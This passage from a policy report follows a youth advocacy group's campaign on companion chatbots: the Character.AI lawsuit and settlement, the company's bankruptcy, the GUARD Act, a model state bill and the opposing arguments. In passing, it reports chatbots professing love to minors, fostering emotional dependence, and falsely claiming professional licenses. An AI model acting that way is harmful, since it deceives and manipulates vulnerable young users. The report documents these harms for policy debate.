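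Defendants usually have to wait until a case is over to appeal, so Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE and two industry groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, supported the request. NetChoice argued that uncertainty about the law could deter investment and that the industry needed prompt guidance from the appeals court. The youth groups instead wanted evidence to come before a constitutional ruling.

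By September 2025, Garcia's lawyers had questioned both founders under oath, initially to establish whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over them. A court filing attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her statement to a Senate subcommittee, described a message that Setzer had written to a chatbot minutes before he died. The lawyers called the message their most significant evidence so far that the app caused his death. Garcia told the senators that she had not been allowed to read it because the company claimed it as a trade secret. Much of the filing was blacked out, so discovery was informing the public less than the youth groups might have hoped.

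### The settlement

Garcia agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google before trial, according to a January 7, 2026, court filing reported in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases and did not disclose the terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

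No jury decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court decided whether its output was speech. Conway's order still stands as one trial judge's view, which other judges can follow or ignore. Settling made sense for families who faced years of appeals, and for companies that risked a damaging precedent. The youth groups cared much more about the precedent than the money, but as outsiders they had no say in the settlement. The children's advocacy group Fairplay welcomed the agreement but warned in its *Statement on Google and Character.AI Settlement with Families* (2026) that "we must not view this settlement as an ending".

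The argument over speech continued in March 2026, when the think tank TechFreedom published *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*. The paper compares a government-controlled LLM to a Soviet library whose history books the state keeps replacing. YPA does not seem to have joined or supported another chatbot lawsuit since Garcia's.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The lawsuits may have added to its problems, but outsiders can't tell by how much because the settlement terms are secret. The company warned that its consumer platform would shut down completely without a buyer, according to Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026).

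Disney offered $20 million to license some of the technology, without access to user data. The $10 million bid for the app and its chat histories came from a company formed in Delaware one day before Character Technologies chose it as lead bidder, according to Brinsa. Character Technologies later identified the fund behind the company as Octave Fund I LLC.

The two opening bids total $30 million, well below the company's debts. A bankruptcy filing also pauses most private lawsuits, so families with new claims would have to compete with the company's other creditors and might recover very little. State enforcement suits, such as those by Kentucky and Pennsylvania, can generally continue, although the states would have trouble collecting any money. Google has far more money, so Conway's decision to keep Google in the case is more useful to future plaintiffs than it seemed in 2025.

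## Joint policy proposals, letters and work with parents

The FTC complaints and the Garcia brief relied on laws that predate companion chatbots. In November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending, YPA and a group of family and consumer organizations published recommendations for a new law.

### The framework on human-like AI

Under the framework, chatbots that "build relationships with users or otherwise behave in a human-like manner" would be for adults only, according to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions*. Human-like features include anything a chatbot does that might convince users it has "humanity, sentience, emotions or desires". Companies offering such chatbots would need "reasonable" age verification. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, and private individuals could also sue under it. Lawmakers could exempt therapeutic chatbots that regulators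 treat like medical devices or that patients use under a doctor's supervision.

The definition depends on how a chatbot behaves, so a company could not avoid the rule by marketing a companion as a productivity tool. But the definition is broad, and it works better for some products than others.

Minors clearly could not use a romantic companion app whose bot tells users that it loves them and missed them, because the bot is expressing emotions and desires. A disclaimer would probably not change this, since a child could still believe the messages.

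A warm homework assistant is harder to classify. "Good work, try the next one" is only polite, but "I was hoping you'd come back" suggests that the software has wishes, and a ten-year-old might believe it. The company could try to remove lines like this and keep its young users, which is presumably what the coalition wants. But an LLM generates new text each time, so nobody can guarantee that it will never sound fond of a student. A cautious company might check every user's age or stop serving minors.

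A supervised therapy tool would probably count as human-like if it expressed concern for its patients, but the exemption could let teenagers use it. The characters in the June 2025 complaint would not qualify because they only claimed to have licenses. It is less clear whether a school counselor's supervision would be enough.

### An alliance of left and right

The coalition includes Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and American Compass, a conservative think tank that is skeptical of free markets. Other members include Fairplay, the Consumer Federation of America, the conservative Christian group Family Policy Alliance, and Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for parents. Axios did not name Encode as a member. YPA probably had a leading role, since its link page calls the document "Our Human-Like AI Framework" and Hiner defended it to Axios. Hiner called AI companions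 a "crutch" that temporarily eases children's loneliness but weakens their ability to connect with other people.

The members probably agree for somewhat different reasons. Consumer groups tend to see chatbots as unsafe products, while conservative family groups worry more about machines displacing family and friends. An adults-only rule suits both, and lets them avoid arguing about what adults should be free to do.

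The conservative members can also act without YPA. In March 2026 a new "pro-family" coalition, the Alliance for a Better Future, announced plans to spend at least eight figures that year on protecting children from AI (Mitchell, 2026), whereas YPA has only a handful of full-time staff. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass chairs the coalition's policy council.

### The GUARD Act

Republican Senator Josh Hawley and four colleagues from both parties introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, shortly before the framework came out. Bereaved parents attended the press conference, according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), published by the senator's office. YPA, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Institute for Families and Technology welcomed the bill as "one part of a national movement", according to *Senators move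 to keep Big Tech's creepy companion bots away from kids*.

The bill would ban AI companions for minors, as the framework recommends, but it defines them more narrowly. Under the current Senate text, which the U.S. Congress published on May 11, 2026, a chatbot must simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction to count as an AI companion. It must also show persistent affection, engage with a user's emotional disclosures, or have a lasting persona that it presents as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

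The bill clearly covers the romantic app. It probably doesn't cover the homework assistant, unless the assistant has a persona or students start telling it about their problems. A tool that can only discuss algebra may be fully exempt, because the bill excludes some chatbots with a narrow purpose. The bill treats the therapy tool less favorably than the framework does, because it has no exemption for the tool and emotional disclosures are central to therapy. Every chatbot would also have to tell users regularly that it does not provide psychological services, which would be odd for a therapy tool that a doctor had prescribed.

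The bill sets strict rules for checking users' ages. Companies could use a government ID, or age information from a bank, app store or operating system account that had already been checked against an ID. They could also use other commercially reasonable methods, but could not rely only on a birth date that the user types in. This is a large change in YPA's position since House Bill 644, which let companies rely on the age users gave.

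The bill's enforcement provisions are much weaker than the framework's. The U.S. attorney general could seek up to $250,000 per violation, while state attorneys general could only ask a court to order a company to stop. The bill gives the FTC no role, and parents could not sue under it. But it preserves state laws that are at least as protective, so families could still use those.

YPA backed the bill anyway. When Representatives Moore and Foushee introduced a House version on April 30, 2026, Hiner praised its "strong protections" in a statement published by Representative Foushee's office (2026). It is unclear whether Encode endorsed it. By then more than 60 organizations supported the Senate bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026). *Outside Support for the GUARD Act* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, lists the National District Attorneys Association and the Jed Foundation,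 which works on suicide prevention, among the supporters.

The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on the day the House version appeared, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by Hawley's office. The Senate bill has been on the calendar since May, and there is no sign of a vote by either full chamber.

### The People-First Chatbot Bill

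YPA also endorsed a model state bill that takes a very different approach. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay released it in January 2026 with more than 70 endorsers, according to EPIC's *Broad, Diverse Coalition Backs New People-First Model Chatbot Bill* (2026). The June version, *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), does not list Encode as an endorser. According to that version, the bill "does not outlaw chatbots". It covers every chatbot and users of all ages.

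The main idea is that chatbots are products, like phone chargers. A company would be liable for any injury its chatbot caused a user, even if it had taken all reasonable care. This is much stricter than negligence, where an injured person has to show that the company was careless.

If a company knows or should know that a user is under 18, the bill would require it to switch off any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of compulsive use, emotional dependence or severe harm such as a suicide attempt. Signs of emotional dependence include distress at the prospect of losing the chatbot. The bill does not require anyone to show an ID, so a romantic app could stay open to a 16-year-old, but it might offer little without the features that foster attachment.

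The bill would also limit how companies use chats for advertising and training, and users could sue for $5,000 per privacy violation. Only public officials could directly enforce the rule about risky features, though families could sue if a child was injured.

The two bills are compatible because the GUARD Act allows stronger state laws, but they have different weaknesses. A ban could prevent harm, but it requires age checks. Liability avoids most of those checks, but families get compensation only after someone is hurt and only if the company can pay, which is a serious limitation given Character.AI's bankruptcy.

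Winters and colleagues say they drafted the bill to survive constitutional challenges, but its liability section is an obvious target for one. In Garcia's case, Judge Conway allowed claims about the app's design but not about the ideas expressed in it, and the model bill does not make that distinction.

Representative Monique Priestley introduced the bill in Vermont in January 2026. The June version does not mention any state that has enacted it.

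### ITIF's objections

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes bans like the one in the GUARD Act. Its *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that such bans would deprive young people of legitimate uses, require problematic age checks and often cover general chatbots too.

ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that companions can serve as tutors, coaches or therapists, and that teenagers can practice social skills with them under less pressure than in real life. It adds that most young people use them as a tool and "don't confuse them with a friend".

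Supporters of regulation have some survey evidence in reply. In August 2026 YPA and 14 other groups sent senators a letter, published by EPIC (2026), that cited a Common Sense Media survey of children aged 9 to 17. Among those who used AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it. A quarter of that group, or about 9% of young AI users, said AI sometimes understood them better than most people do. One in five said it would be hard to give up AI for a month.

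These figures are compatible with ITIF's claim about most young people, but 9% is still a lot of children. They don't show whether confiding in a chatbot does harm, and Hiner's claim that companions weaken real relationships needs better evidence than this.

The privacy objection is stronger. A company can't identify minors without checking adults as well, and the GUARD Act would freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. EFF criticized the original bill as an "age-gating mandate" that could reach nearly every public chatbot, including customer service bots. The committee's text requires accounts and age checks only for AI companions. Companies would also have to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it in transit, delete it when they no longer need it and never sell it. These rules would reduce the risk of a leak, but people could no longer talk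 to a companion anonymously.

ITIF's point about general chatbots also still partly applies after the amendment. A teenager might ask ChatGPT for help with an essay and then describe a breakup. If the chatbot keeps responding warmly, it could meet the bill's definition of a companion. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told K-12 Dive that there was a "gray area" around school tutoring tools with personas. Washington state avoided this problem by explicitly exempting educational tools from its 2026 chatbot law.

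Supporters have reason to distrust exemptions, though. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have been trying to get some of their key products left out of state chatbot rules. A narrow exemption for schoolwork seems reasonable, but a broad one for "general-purpose assistants" would leave out the chatbots that most teenagers use.

ITIF prefers parental controls, which let parents allow a companion if they think it helps their child. The GUARD Act gives such parents no say. But controls protect only the children whose parents turn them on. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), ITIF accepts that recent suicides and violence show "a clear need for effective chatbot regulations", and recommends transparency and targeted safeguards.

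### Letters against preemption

State bills have little effect if Congress overrides them (called preemption). In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill.

Common Sense Media, Encode, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, YPA and Fairplay then wrote to the party leaders in both chambers: John Thune, Chuck Schumer, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries. Their letter is undated, but they must have written it between July 1 and July 23, because it mentions that the Senate had voted and that the White House's AI Action Plan was still to come. They welcomed federal protections for children as long as states could keep making their own laws.

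More than 170 organizations and individuals signed the letter. YPA and the other four groups are listed first, and nearly all the other names follow in alphabetical order, which suggests that the five organized it.

That November, Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the annual defense bill, and opponents sent another letter on November 19. It is unclear whether YPA signed it. Congress passed the defense bill without preemption, but the idea came back. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This is harder to refuse than a moratorium alone because it includes measures safety groups want.

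In the August 2026 letter, YPA and the other groups instead supported the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would bar chatbot advertising to minors, stop companies from training models on minors' data and restrict features such as push notifications and typing bubbles. States could still pass stronger laws. The groups wrote to the Senate Commerce Committee in the week it was due to consider the bill. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. The Youth AI Privacy Act was probably one of them.

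### What signatures show

The National Declaration on AI and Kids' Safety, from May 2025, brought together many of the same political camps. Its signers called on companies to fix harms quickly and to test products extensively with minors before release, according to The Daily Signal's *Coalition Calls for Lawmakers, Tech Industry to Make AI Safer for Kids*. The signers included Wes Hodges of the conservative Heritage Foundation and Alix Fraser of Issue One, a left-of-center group. It is unconfirmed whether YPA signed. The declaration is easier to sign than the framework because signers can support more testing without deciding whether a 16-year-old may use a companion chatbot.

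A signature shows that an organization was willing to be publicly associated with a text. This can do real political damage to a conservative group that joins Public Citizen, or to Public Citizen when it joins a conservative group, and lawmakers notice it. But signing takes a few minutes and does not show that the group helped write the text, lobbied for it or consulted its members.

Long lists of signers can also make support look broader than it is. The July 2025 signers include a public library, two state legislators and several law firms. One of the firms, the Social Media Victims Law Center, represented Garcia and has a financial interest in states being able to make technology companies liable.

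### Work with bereaved parents

Most of YPA's documented work with parents consists of supporting the same letters and legislation. ParentsSOS, a group of parents who lost children to online harms, signed the July 2025 and August 2026 letters with YPA, as did ParentsTogether Action and the Becca Schmill Foundation. YPA and ParentsSOS also endorsed the People-First Chatbot Bill.

The parents have an authority that student lobbyists lack. At the launch of the People-First Chatbot Bill, Cheryl McCormick Brown of ParentsSOS, whose daughter McKenna died at 16, described social media as "a massive, uncontrolled experiment" on young people and urged states not to repeat it. Young people can speak from experience of using these products, which parents usually can't.

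Hiner has also appeared on the podcast *Scrolling 2 Death* in an episode about parents and young people working together. But there is no evidence that YPA arranged for the bereaved parents to attend the GUARD Act events. Fairplay's *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025) noted that Hawley had already held a hearing where such parents testified. The parents' groups would very likely have been prominent in this campaign without YPA.

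### The claimed win in Virginia

YPA advertises "a Virginia Advocacy Win" on its link page and promises to explain how it "secured real wins" there. The link's title and description do not name a bill or describe what YPA did. Bills on chatbots reportedly died in Virginia's 2026 session, so the win was probably not a chatbot law. It could have been a social media measure or a smaller step, such as a favorable committee vote, which campaigners often celebrate. The only evidence for the win so far is YPA's own statement, as with its claim about KOSA. The clearest sign of YPA's work in Virginia is a column in the *Richmond Times-Dispatch* arguing that chatbots were harming children.
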